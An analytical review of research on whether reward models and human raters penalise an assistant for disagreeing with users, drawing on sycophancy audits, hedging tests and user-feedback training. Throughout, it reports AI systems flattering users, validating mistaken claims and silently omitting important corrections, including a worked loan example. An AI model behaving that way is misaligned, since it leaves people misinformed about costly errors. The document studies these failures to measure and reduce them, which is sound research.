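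Papadatos and Freedman had a language model comment on a poem three times: for a user who said they really liked it, one who said they really disliked it, and one who gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged how often each opinion made the comments more positive than they were without one. The positivity gap is the difference between these two rates. It is near zero for an assistant that ignores the user's taste and 100 points for one that follows it completely. The researchers used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments per prompt. As N grew, the gap widened when they selected comments by the original scores of a reward model called UltraRM, and narrowed when they used the penalised scores.

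With a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, the original scores already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. So even then, not every reward model shared UltraRM's bias. Papadatos and Freedman suggest this may be because Starling-RM learned only from AI-generated preferences, which may carry less human bias, or because it was too small to learn the bias.

Two differences reconcile this success with the later failure. The probe's training data separated sycophancy from agreement with a correct user, a distinction the agreement direction lacks. Papadatos and Freedman noticed that their first examples taught the probe to count all agreement as sycophancy, so they added film reviews where agreeing with a correct user counted as acceptable. The difference between the tasks probably matters more. Nobody is right or wrong about liking a poem, so the penalty had no useful agreement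 to remove, and the poem test could not have detected whether it also lowered the scores of replies that agree with users who are right about facts.

### The disagreement or its wording?

Because disagreement so often comes with a hedge or a negative word, a reward model might be marking down the wording instead.

There is strong evidence that reward models penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and checked how often these still scored above plainly stated wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for DeBERTa to 31 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one about three-quarters of the time. Even when both versions of an answer were wrong, and a hedge was therefore appropriate, the same model favoured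 the hedged version on fewer than 1% of maths questions.

This matters for an assistant that disagrees politely. If the loan warning begins with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think this plan is a mistake", it may score lower than a response with no warning because it hedges, not because it contradicts the borrower. A developer who sees such warnings disappear in training could easily mistake the cause. Unlike the bias towards agreement, the bias against hedging was also easy to remove. Subtracting a single direction reduced the average drop in accuracy to about zero, with no loss on RewardBench 2.

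But hedging can't explain the bias towards agreement in the table above, because both replies in that test had the same plain form. It also doesn't obviously explain the results of Shapira and colleagues, because in their example about muscle and fat, the agreeing reply is the vaguer of the two.

There is weaker evidence that reward models penalise negative words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as a reply. The vocabularies had about 128,000 entries for some models and 256,000 for others, including word fragments and pieces of computer code. Words with positive associations, according to two standard word lists, scored higher than negative ones, but negative words scored higher when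 the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever. The reward models were apparently scoring how well a word suited the question.

One-word replies can't contradict anybody, so this result doesn't settle how the word "mistake" affects the score of a warning about a loan. It does count against the simplest explanation, that negative words lose points wherever they appear. Christian and colleagues also found a bias towards common words in seven to ten of the ten reward models, depending on the prompt. A matched pair of replies should therefore use equally common words, as well as sentences of equal length.

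Their results are also a reason not to generalise too far from a handful of reward models. One model ranked "love", "wonder" and "hope" highest, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" highest. Fein and colleagues' three Skywork models share a training procedure and differ only in the underlying language model, yet they favoured mistaken users on 24% to 43% of questions, depending on the model. The large AI companies mostly keep their reward models private, and those could fall above or below this range.

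### What a comparison with false agreement leaves out

None of these tests measures the disagreement penalty, because they mostly compare stating a disagreement with false agreement rather than with omission. The two comparisons are related by simple arithmetic. For a given prompt x:

r(x, agree) − r(x, state) = [r(x, agree) − r(x, omit)] + [r(x, omit) − r(x, state)]

The left-hand side is what Shapira and colleagues measured. The first bracket is the bonus for adding agreement to a reply that would otherwise neither agree nor disagree, and the second is the disagreement penalty. We can't work out the size or sign of either part from a test that reports only their sum.

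Suppose a reward model gives an invented score of 1.5 to a reply that calls the borrower's plan sound, 1.0 to one that calls it a mistake and 0.6 to one that only lists lenders. Agreement scores 0.5 more than correction, so the reward model looks sycophantic. But the disagreement penalty is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so an assistant would score higher by adding the warning to a reply that only lists lenders. In this example, the bias comes entirely from the extra reward for praise.

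A reward model that scored agreeing at −0.5, correcting at 0.4 and keeping quiet at 1.0 would pass every test in this section and still have a disagreement penalty of 0.6. This pattern seems quite plausible, because false agreement contains an error that a reward model can detect, and silence does not.

Quiz questions are badly suited to measuring omission. If someone asks whether muscle can turn into fat, a reply that leaves out the correction doesn't answer the question. The replies that Fein and colleagues used fall between omission and explicit correction. "The answer is B" contradicts a user who suggested C but doesn't tell them that they were wrong. A test can separate silence from correction only if the user's mistake is incidental to the request, as when the borrower asks only about interest rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale includes omission, but they applied it to people's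 choices rather than to reward models' scores.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested assistants rather than reward models, but their prompts did not depend on the user being annoyed. They wrote 300 false claims and presented each one both alone and inside a routine work request that supplied background, specified the output and discouraged unsolicited comments. The eight assistants corrected 80% to 99% of the claims presented alone. When the claims they had corrected appeared inside a work request, the assistants left many uncorrected, from 19% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 90% for GPT-5.1.

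Some of this silence is obedience, since the request discouraged extra comments, and the rates would presumably be lower otherwise. The experiment also can't show whether reward models encouraged the silence. It does show that replies to calm users can often omit corrections, which tests of false agreement would mostly miss. There appears to be no published study that compares a reward model's scores for a reply containing such a correction and the same reply with only the correction deleted.

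## Does a displeased user change how reward models score disagreement?

No published study appears to have scored the same reply with and without its disagreement, for users who do and don't show displeasure. Fein and colleagues varied whether a reply agreed with the user, but not the user's mood. The closest study of mood varied the user but kept each reply the same. We therefore don't know even whether a user's displeasure makes reward models score disagreement higher or lower.

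Tests in which the user pushes back come a little closer to answering this question. In some of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, the user challenges an earlier answer. But these challenges express doubt rather than annoyance, and the alternative to correcting the user was false agreement, not silence. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of four rebuttals, from a simple objection to one backed by a citation. The later rebuttals add apparent evidence, not anger, and the researchers tested language models at successive stages of training rather than reward models.

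Longer conversations seem the most promising place to look. *FIGS* (2026) tested assistants over five user turns. An AI judge quoted the clearest instance of each sycophantic failure, and only 6% of these quotes came from the first reply, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Choosing the clearest instance probably favours later replies, but a test that stops after one reply would still miss most of the failures.

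### The nearest experiment

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, inferred psychological profiles from the posts of 1,667 Reddit users and sorted the profiles into six types. The "distressed" type is anxious, lacks confidence and wants reassurance, while the "driven" type is calm and ambitious and wants concrete steps.

The researchers then had GPT-4o answer 127 questions without any profile. Of these, 77 were public-opinion questions and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their new haircut looks bad. Three reward models each scored every answer seven times, once with the question alone and once with each of the six profiles before the question. The table gives the change in score that each profile produced, in standard deviations. Each average in the last row is the simple mean of the six figures above it.

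| Profile | Skywork | DeBERTa | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed, vulnerable | −1.12 | −1.08 | +0.76 |
| Driven, assertive | −1.02 | −1.11 | +0.31 |
| Risk-seeking, detached | −1.12 | −1.16 | +0.61 |
| Nonconformist, sceptical | −1.07 | −0.89 | +0.71 |
| Supportive, conventional | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
| Self-actualised | −1.09 | −0.91 | +0.77 |
| Average | −1.07 | −1.01 | +0.62 |

Harry and colleagues emphasise the first row. They conclude that ArmoRM favours vulnerable users as much as possible and Skywork penalises them as much as possible, so an assistant's treatment of such users would depend on which reward model its developer chose.

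The other rows make this hard to accept. DeBERTa's scores fell more for the driven and risk-seeking users than for the distressed one, and Skywork's changed about the same amount for the distressed and risk-seeking users. Scores with the distressed profile differed from the average of the other five profiles by only about +0.16 in ArmoRM, −0.09 in DeBERTa and −0.06 in Skywork. Most of the shift seems to come from adding any profile at all. ArmoRM is a partial exception, because its scores rose much less for the driven user than for the rest.

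Any profile might move a score, partly because it adds text. The profile was a long card listing personality scores, values, motivations and attitudes to risk, and the question-only condition had nothing in its place. An equally long but irrelevant card, such as one about the user's laptop, would have shown how much of the shift came from the extra text. The card also ended with guidance on communication style and advice. GPT-4o wrote its answers without seeing this guidance, so a reward model could reasonably score them lower for not following it, whichever profile the card described.

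Other work also suggests that reward models can react strongly to the mere presence of personal information. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short identity statements before otherwise identical replies. A reward model trained on a Reddit legal-advice forum preferred replies that began with "I am black", "I am hispanic" or "I am white" to the same replies without a statement 91% to 99% of the time. When both replies had a statement, its preferences were weaker, at 73% to 82%. However, the statements were attached to the reply, so they described the person giving advice rather than the person asking for it.

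### What the shifts can't tell us

The two reward models' scores shift in opposite directions for vulnerable users, but this needn't be a contradiction. Harry and colleagues argue that both models can't be right, because one predicts that these users will like the answer and the other predicts that they will dislike it. That argument compares scores across different prompts. A reward model trained on pairs of replies, such as Skywork's, makes no such prediction, because its scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. ArmoRM, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note, learned from ratings of single replies, so its constant has some basis in data. The two models' shifts therefore don't mean the same thing.

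An assistant trained with Skywork wouldn't necessarily learn to neglect distressed users, because a constant shared by every reply to a prompt doesn't affect training. The constant can do harm if developers use raw scores to choose which conversations to train on, because conversations with distressed users might then drop out of the data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of a pool of replies, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's typical score. This changed 23% to 50% of the selected replies.

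A similar pattern appeared in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), which varied how politely a prompt addressed eight AI judges that rate the relevance of search results or recommendations. Most changed little. Where tone did matter, it seemed to make the judge more or less lenient overall, rather than better at telling good results from bad. A user's annoyance could likewise lower every score and leave the disagreement penalty unchanged. It could also change the penalty without lowering every score, and scores for a single reply aren't enough to tell which happened.

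The experiment's main limitation for our purposes is that it had only one answer to each question, and most of the questions didn't contain a belief that the answer could contradict. If Skywork's score for a candid reply falls by 1.1 when the user is distressed, the score for a version that leaves out the disagreement might fall by 0.5, 1.1 or 2.0. The penalty for disagreement would then rise, stay the same or fall, respectively.

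The profiles also describe distress and temperament rather than displeasure. The nonconformist user, who is blunt and questions authority, is perhaps the closest of the six to someone who resents being contradicted, but the profile doesn't describe the user as annoyed. The study does show that descriptions of the user can change scores substantially, so a displeasure effect is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one in either direction.

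### Should a score ignore the user's mood?

Harry and colleagues judge their results by a principle they call state-invariance, which holds that a given reply to a given question should receive the same score whatever the user's psychological state:

r(q, a, y) = r(q, a′, y) for any two states a and a′

Scoring a reply is like evaluating a teacher. A good teacher reassures an anxious student and gets straight to the point with a confident one, but an evaluator shouldn't mark the teacher down for having anxious students.

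The borrower's irritation doesn't change what they will owe if the coins become worthless, so a warning worth giving to a calm borrower is usually worth giving to an irritated one. Scores that follow users' feelings can also affect people who never asked for flattery. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on conversations with simulated users, using the users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model wasn't told which ones.

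The researchers then gave the trained model posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Among posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the share the model cleared rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users. Asking for honesty barely reduced this effect. Averaged over the training runs in which a quarter or half of the users were validation-seekers, the increase was 11 points for posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 for those who didn't.

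The problem persisted when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reactions in the reward calculation with an AI judge's rating of the whole conversation. The judge's instructions didn't mention agreement. Among posters who asked for honesty, increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to half still raised the rate by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The judge could read how users responded to each reply, so it probably rewarded replies that had pleased them.

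Some reward models learn directly from users' reactions. *WildReward* (2026) labels replies according to the user's next message and reserves its high labels mainly for clear approval. Corrections that annoy people would presumably get lower labels, and a reward model trained on them might learn to mark down corrections in general. These results are a strong reason not to treat a user's reaction as a measure of quality. They are weaker evidence about how a user's mood before the reply affects scores, because a reward model could take that mood into account without rewarding replies that would improve it.

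Taken literally, however, the principle conflicts with Harry and colleagues' wish for assistants to adapt to their users. Suppose a reassuring reply should score higher than a brisk one when the user is anxious. If both replies must keep the same scores when the user is confident, the reassuring one will score higher then too. Because the ranking is the same for every user, training on the scores can't teach an assistant to reassure one user and be brisk with another. They end the paper by calling for reward models that respond to psychological context in "principled, consistent ways", which their equation rules out.

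Some of what the paper counts as bias may be a sensible judgement that a generic answer doesn't suit a particular person. The researchers wrote the 50 dilemmas so that an anxious, cautious user and a confident, risk-tolerant one *should* get different advice, and the shifts were largest on these questions. Differences between the seven conditions accounted for 22% to 60% of the variation in scores on the dilemmas, depending on the reward model, but only 3% to 23% on the public-opinion questions.

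A weaker principle avoids these problems. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which is about demographic details in prompts, requires similar behaviour on the things that matter to the task rather than identical text. In the loan case, the borrower should learn that the plan is a mistake whatever their mood, but the wording of the warning can vary with it.

Changing a model's tone can affect the substance of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer were about 40% more likely to reinforce users' false beliefs, with the largest effect when users expressed sadness. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this, attributing much of the decline in factuality and reliability after one common form of training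 to the conversations used as training data rather than to their warm wording. It recommends adapting tone to the user while preserving correctness and honesty. Whether this works seems to depend heavily on the method.

### Receptive wording without giving up the point

Psychologists call language receptive if it shows a willingness to engage with another person's view while still disagreeing. Typical signs include acknowledging the other view, pointing out common ground, hedging and phrasing things positively. A receptive warning to the borrower might be: "Comparing lenders first is sensible, and I can see why you want a good rate. I do think the plan is a mistake, though, because you will owe the whole loan even if the coins become worthless."

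In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people value this. They took comments telling posters on the same Reddit forum that they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each comment to be more receptive, and kept the verdict the same 97.9% of the time, but several common measures of sycophancy rated the rewritten comments as more sycophantic. A study that relied on those measures could therefore count tactful disagreement as sycophancy.

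In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to those versions. The gain was slightly larger, at 1.66 points, among participants who themselves thought the poster was in the wrong, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain it. For replies written by language models, the gain was only 0.13 points, perhaps because the originals were already fairly receptive.

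The participants were bystanders rather than the people being criticised, and the study did not vary how annoyed the poster was. But the results show that people can dislike a blunt correction without wanting it removed.

Isley and colleagues also found a way to change a model's tone with little effect on its judgement. They presented each situation to a model twice, as the user's own story and as a neutral third-person account, and checked in which version the model blamed the user more. On their scale, 0.5 means no overall difference, and higher values mean the model is more lenient when the user tells the story. Asking for more receptive replies raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first wrote their reply and then revised only its manner, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

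The same order would work for a test of reward models. A researcher would fix the disagreement first, then produce blunt and receptive versions of it and check that each still tells the user that they are mistaken. The receptive versions need particular care because they often contain hedges, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. The hedge they used, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", expresses uncertainty about a fact, whereas a receptive hedge is often just polite. If reward models score both kinds of hedge alike, they could penalise the wording that makes disagreement easier to accept.

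### Which differences would be faults?

A reward model can thus treat calm and displeased users differently without being at fault. What matters is which replies gain on which others.

| Change when the user is displeased | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|
| Every reply gains or loses the same amount | Not for training an assistant, but it can distort comparisons between conversations |
| A receptive correction gains on a blunt one | No |
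| Silence gains on a correction of a trivial slip | Usually not |
| Silence gains on a warning the user has already heard | Usually not |
| Silence gains on a new and important correction, even a receptive one | Yes |
| False agreement gains on a correct correction | Yes |

The fourth row applies to the original loan conversation, in which the assistant had already raised concerns. Repeating them to an impatient borrower would add little unless the assistant had something new to say, so a reward model could reasonably give a higher score to a reply that moves on. That reasoning doesn't apply if the borrower has never heard that they would owe the whole loan.

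To allow for tone, a test can compare the best wording of each kind of reply:

penalty after allowing for tone = (highest score with disagreement omitted) − (highest score with disagreement stated)

The silent and correcting replies need the same number of versions, since the highest of ten scores tends to exceed the highest of three. A positive result for an important mistake means the reward model scores silence above every correction the researchers tried, which would be a serious fault whatever the user's mood. If the result is negative for calm users and positive for displeased ones, the user's displeasure has caused the fault.

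A smaller shift can also matter. In the earlier example, the penalty rises from −2.0 to −1.1 when the user is annoyed. If β = 1 and the assistant starts out equally likely to give either reply, the ideal training formula produces an assistant that corrects calm users 88% of the time and annoyed users 75% of the time. Annoyance is a poor reason to tell someone less often about an error that could cost them $50,000.

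Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that human raters favour validating replies more strongly when the user seems closed to disagreement, which gives some reason to look for a similar shift in reward models.

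## Do human raters mark disagreement down?

On average, raters slightly favour agreement, and much of what looks like dislike of disagreement is a reasonable preference for replies that agree with users who are right. The preference for agreement varies with the rater and with what the user has said. It is often stronger when the user seems closed to disagreement, which is the closest thing to evidence about displeased users.

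No published study appears to have asked people to choose between two otherwise identical replies, only one of which disagrees with the user. The evidence comes from choices between replies that differ in many ways.

### The early evidence

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ could be +1, 0 or −1, depending on which reply had more of it. A logistic regression then gave each feature a weight α:

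P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split into 23 parts. If agreeable replies also tend to be more empathetic, for example, the regression can separate the effect of empathy from that of agreement.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in pairs left out of its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, about a quarter of the penalty imagined in the loan example.

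However, the regression gives agreement the same weight in every conversation. Some raters might prefer agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. If users are mostly right, those raters would produce a positive weight, as would raters who always prefer agreement. Including truthfulness as a separate feature helps, but only as far as GPT-4 could judge it. To tell the two kinds of rater apart, researchers need to know whether each user was right.

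### A larger audit

Bhattacharjee and colleagues added that information in October 2026. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and graded the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. They used an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to assess how well supported each claim was and to place each reply on their seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

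Their main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

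A tie means that the judge put both replies on the same step of the scale. The rater still chose one of them, but must have done so for some other reason. More ties make the margin smaller, however strongly raters feel about the other pairs.

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These shares correspond to score differences of about 0.36 for the first two datasets and 0.10 for Community Alignment. With ties included, Chatbot Arena's margin is smaller than HH-RLHF's only because its replies tied more often.

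The margins stayed positive when two other AI models did the grading, though any two of the three judges agreed on which reply was more agreeable, or that the replies tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random grading errors would pull the shares above towards 50%, so the raters' real preference may be somewhat stronger. But unlike the earlier regression, the audit didn't adjust for features such as empathy, so some of the preference for agreeable replies may be a preference for those features.

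### When the user is wrong

A preference for agreement is a problem mainly when the user is mistaken. The next table gives the same margin for different kinds of claim. The moral and interpersonal category covers cases like one of the researchers' worked examples, in which a tenant plans to wreck a landlord's ratings from several accounts after the landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems.

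| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF's raters look fairly sensible, favouring agreement with valid factual claims about four times as strongly as agreement with invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena's voters instead favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by their largest margin in the table. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

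These contrasts are easy to overinterpret. Each example is labelled according to its least supported claim, and the average example contains more than two claims, so an "invalid" example may still contain much that deserves agreement. The two replies in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and the more agreeable reply may simply come from the better model. Community Alignment's raters also don't always favour replies that disagree with mistaken users. Among its US annotators, the margin for false factual claims was +10.1, although this rests on only 375 pairs, drawn from about 125 choices among four replies.

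The audit also has a more direct test. The judge flagged replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have, and replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim. When only one reply in a pair had a given flag, raters chose the flagged reply this often:

| The flagged reply | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged | 58% | 55% | 50% |
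| Wrongly challenged a valid claim | 41% | 26% | 39% |

The first row is the best available estimate of the rater penalty for warranted disagreement, which is about 0.3 in HH-RLHF, 0.2 in Chatbot Arena and zero in Community Alignment. These figures may be a little high because the judge flagged some acceptable replies, which raters may have had good reason to choose. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test cases, and in the rest it always flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable.

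The second row shows that raters dislike being wrongly contradicted. Chatbot Arena's voters rejected replies that wrongly challenged the user about three-quarters of the time. Caution about disagreement is partly justified if assistants often disagree when the user is right, and some of the overall preference for agreeable replies must come from these cases.

A penalty of 0.3 is small but could still matter. If a reward model copied it exactly, the ideal training formula would make an assistant 1.3 times as likely to let a mistake pass, relative to correcting it, with β = 1, and 2.5 times as likely with β = 3. Real training may depend less on the penalty. Yang and colleagues followed three families of open models through training and found that the preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which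 models learn to imitate example replies.

The averages also obscure differences between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. From low to high stakes, the margin in favour of agreeable replies rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and barely changed in Community Alignment. If the Chatbot Arena pattern holds for loans, an assistant trained on that dataset's votes would serve a borrower with $50,000 at risk badly.

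### Users who don't want to be contradicted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also split the margins by how open the user seemed to disagreement. The table compares the margins for more open and closed ("low openness") users who made the same kind of claim. For contested claims, the more open group consists of users who gave mixed signals, because the paper's table of selected results has no figure for fully open users.

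| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (open → closed) | +13.9 → +19.3 | +13.4 → +21.8 | +3.2 → +8.6 |
| Unverifiable (open → closed) | +8.4 → +5.6 | +5.3 → +17.2 | −0.9 → −1.4 |
| Contested (mixed → closed) | +11.7 → +19.5 | +6.0 → +18.8 | +11.6 → +6.2 |

When the user's claim is valid, raters in all three datasets favour agreement five to eight points more if the user is closed to disagreement. This isn't obviously a fault, because these users are right and gain little from a challenge. It may even be good manners to agree more plainly with them when they are upset.

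For the other two kinds of claim, only Chatbot Arena shows a consistent increase, of about 12 points each time. Its voters, unlike the other datasets' raters, rate replies to their own prompts. This fits the idea that people who don't want to be contradicted vote against contradiction, while a paid worker reading or imagining the same conversation cares less about it. But the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. It reports only combinations with more than 100 pairs. In Chatbot Arena, a combination close to that minimum would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, enough to account for the whole increase.

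The selection omits the most important row, which is users who are wrong and closed to disagreement. The table covers users who are wrong but open to it. For them, the margin was −3.5 in Chatbot Arena, +6.7 in HH-RLHF and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters thus slightly preferred the less agreeable reply when they were wrong but had invited criticism. Their margin on invalid moral claims was +23.4, so those who were wrong and closed to disagreement may well have strongly preferred validation. This is a guess, since the moral claims may differ from the rest in other respects.

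Even a complete table wouldn't measure the effect of displeasure. Nobody assigned users to be open or closed, so closed users may have raised different subjects and received different replies. An emotional user might also prefer the more agreeable reply because it is kinder, and might have liked a kinder correction just as much.

### Softening and silence

A rater who prefers the more agreeable reply on the seven-step scale might be choosing a gentle challenge over a harsh one, silence over a challenge, or praise over silence. Only choosing silence over a challenge penalises disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave omission its own step on the scale, but they don't report its results separately. Their flag for failing to challenge a claim also combines silence with open endorsement.

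Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, come a little closer to separating them. They used GPT-4o to check the chosen and rejected replies in preference data for three habits: validating the user's feelings or perspective, being indirect (hedging or giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance), and accepting the user's framing without questioning it. For example, when one user wrote that they felt they had a "psycho girlfriend", one reply accepted the framing by agreeing that there might be some concerning behaviours, while another suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of using labels.

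They examined pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, taken from three datasets, and a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Habit | Advice, chosen | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Being indirect | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the third are not. Accepting the framing is the closest of the three to omitting a disagreement, because the reply answers without challenging the user's premise. HH-RLHF's raters neither rewarded nor penalised this on average. With 10,000 pairs, a true difference of two or more points would probably have shown up.

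This is some of the best evidence that raters don't penalise disagreement heavily, but it isn't conclusive. Many premises need no challenge, so the average may hide a preference for silence where one was needed. Pairs in which both replies treat the premise alike also dilute any difference, much as ties do in the larger audit. In the same dataset, that audit found a 2.3-point gap between chosen and rejected replies in the share that wrongly let a claim pass. The two studies measure slightly different things, but both suggest that the overall effect is small.

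The half of the table that covers advice questions isn't purely about human raters, because one of the three datasets, UltraFeedback, consists of judgements by AI.

The preference for indirect replies fits Isley and colleagues' finding that people like receptive criticism better than blunt criticism. It is harder to reconcile with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise hedged answers, although *ELEPHANT* also counts vague advice as indirect. A reward model could apparently learn to penalise a form of politeness that its raters liked.

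### Who is the rater?

A correction that an outsider admires can irritate the user who receives it. A user who rates a reply may be defending a plan or a belief, and the reply may have annoyed them. A paid worker who is asked to judge as if they were the user is somewhere between the user and an outsider.

Outsiders seem willing to accept disagreement. The people who preferred receptive criticism in Isley and colleagues' experiment were all outsiders. People whom Sharma and colleagues asked to compare replies about common misconceptions usually, but not reliably, preferred the truthful reply.

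*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes both of the other kinds of rater. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict from a Reddit forum, where other members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read one AI reply, which either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum, and answered questions from the poster's point of view.

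In a second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers set up the model either to affirm the user's actions or not to.

Participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total, who also trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

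Real users didn't seem to favour affirmation more than people who only imagined being the user. That is mildly surprising, since you might expect criticism to hurt more when it is about your own behaviour. But the conflicts weren't comparable. The first experiment used cases with a clear verdict against the poster, while participants in the second were asked for ambiguous and fairly minor ones, in which affirmation may often have been reasonable.

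The ratings are also not directly comparable to preference data, because each participant saw only one kind of AI and never had to choose between affirmation and criticism. The study didn't make participants annoyed with the AI beforehand, and the alternative to affirmation was a reply that didn't take their side, rather than one that offered no opinion.

One exploratory result was that the affirming model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. Users therefore gave higher ratings to a combination of praise and omission. People who had talked to the affirming model about their own conflict also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their ratings of the model's responses are a poor guide to whether the missing perspective would have been useful to them.

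### When displeased users supply the training data

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of training a model on users' own reactions. A thumbs-down doesn't show whether the reply was wrong, rude or merely unwelcome, so an annoyed user can mark down a sound correction. The model became more sycophantic, as one would expect if users tend to mark disagreement down.

The episode can't show how much users mark disagreement down, because the ratings weren't the only change in the update and an assistant's behaviour doesn't reveal how users rated individual corrections. People's reactions were also mixed. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI withdrew the update in response to public concern about sycophancy. Users may reward flattery in a single reply and still object to an assistant that flatters them all the time.

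*WildReward* takes the idea further by training a reward model entirely on what users wrote next. Its researchers first sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. A language model then labelled follow-ups on a larger scale, and the researchers discarded the neutral ones. The remaining 186,000 or so examples each received a score:

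| Score | The user's next message |
|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the reply |
| 2 | Points out an error |
| 3 | Engages with the reply, for example with a relevant question |
| 4 | Expresses satisfaction |

If an assistant correctly tells the borrower that the plan is a mistake and the borrower replies "That's wrong, stop lecturing me", the correction will probably score 1 or 2. If the assistant had only listed lenders, the borrower might have asked a follow-up question about interest rates, and the list would have scored 3.

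The researchers found and fixed this problem for one kind of unwelcome reply. Users often complain when an assistant refuses a harmful request, even if the refusal is justified. The researchers used a language model to find such complaints and correct about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the data. In a standard test, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a justified refusal 90.4% of the time with the correction, but only 28.5% without it.

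Refusing a request differs from contradicting a belief, and because refusals look so alike, they may be unusually sensitive to a few bad labels. But in both cases, a user dislikes a reply that is right, and the reward model learns that replies of that kind are bad. The researchers describe no similar check for complaints about correct answers.

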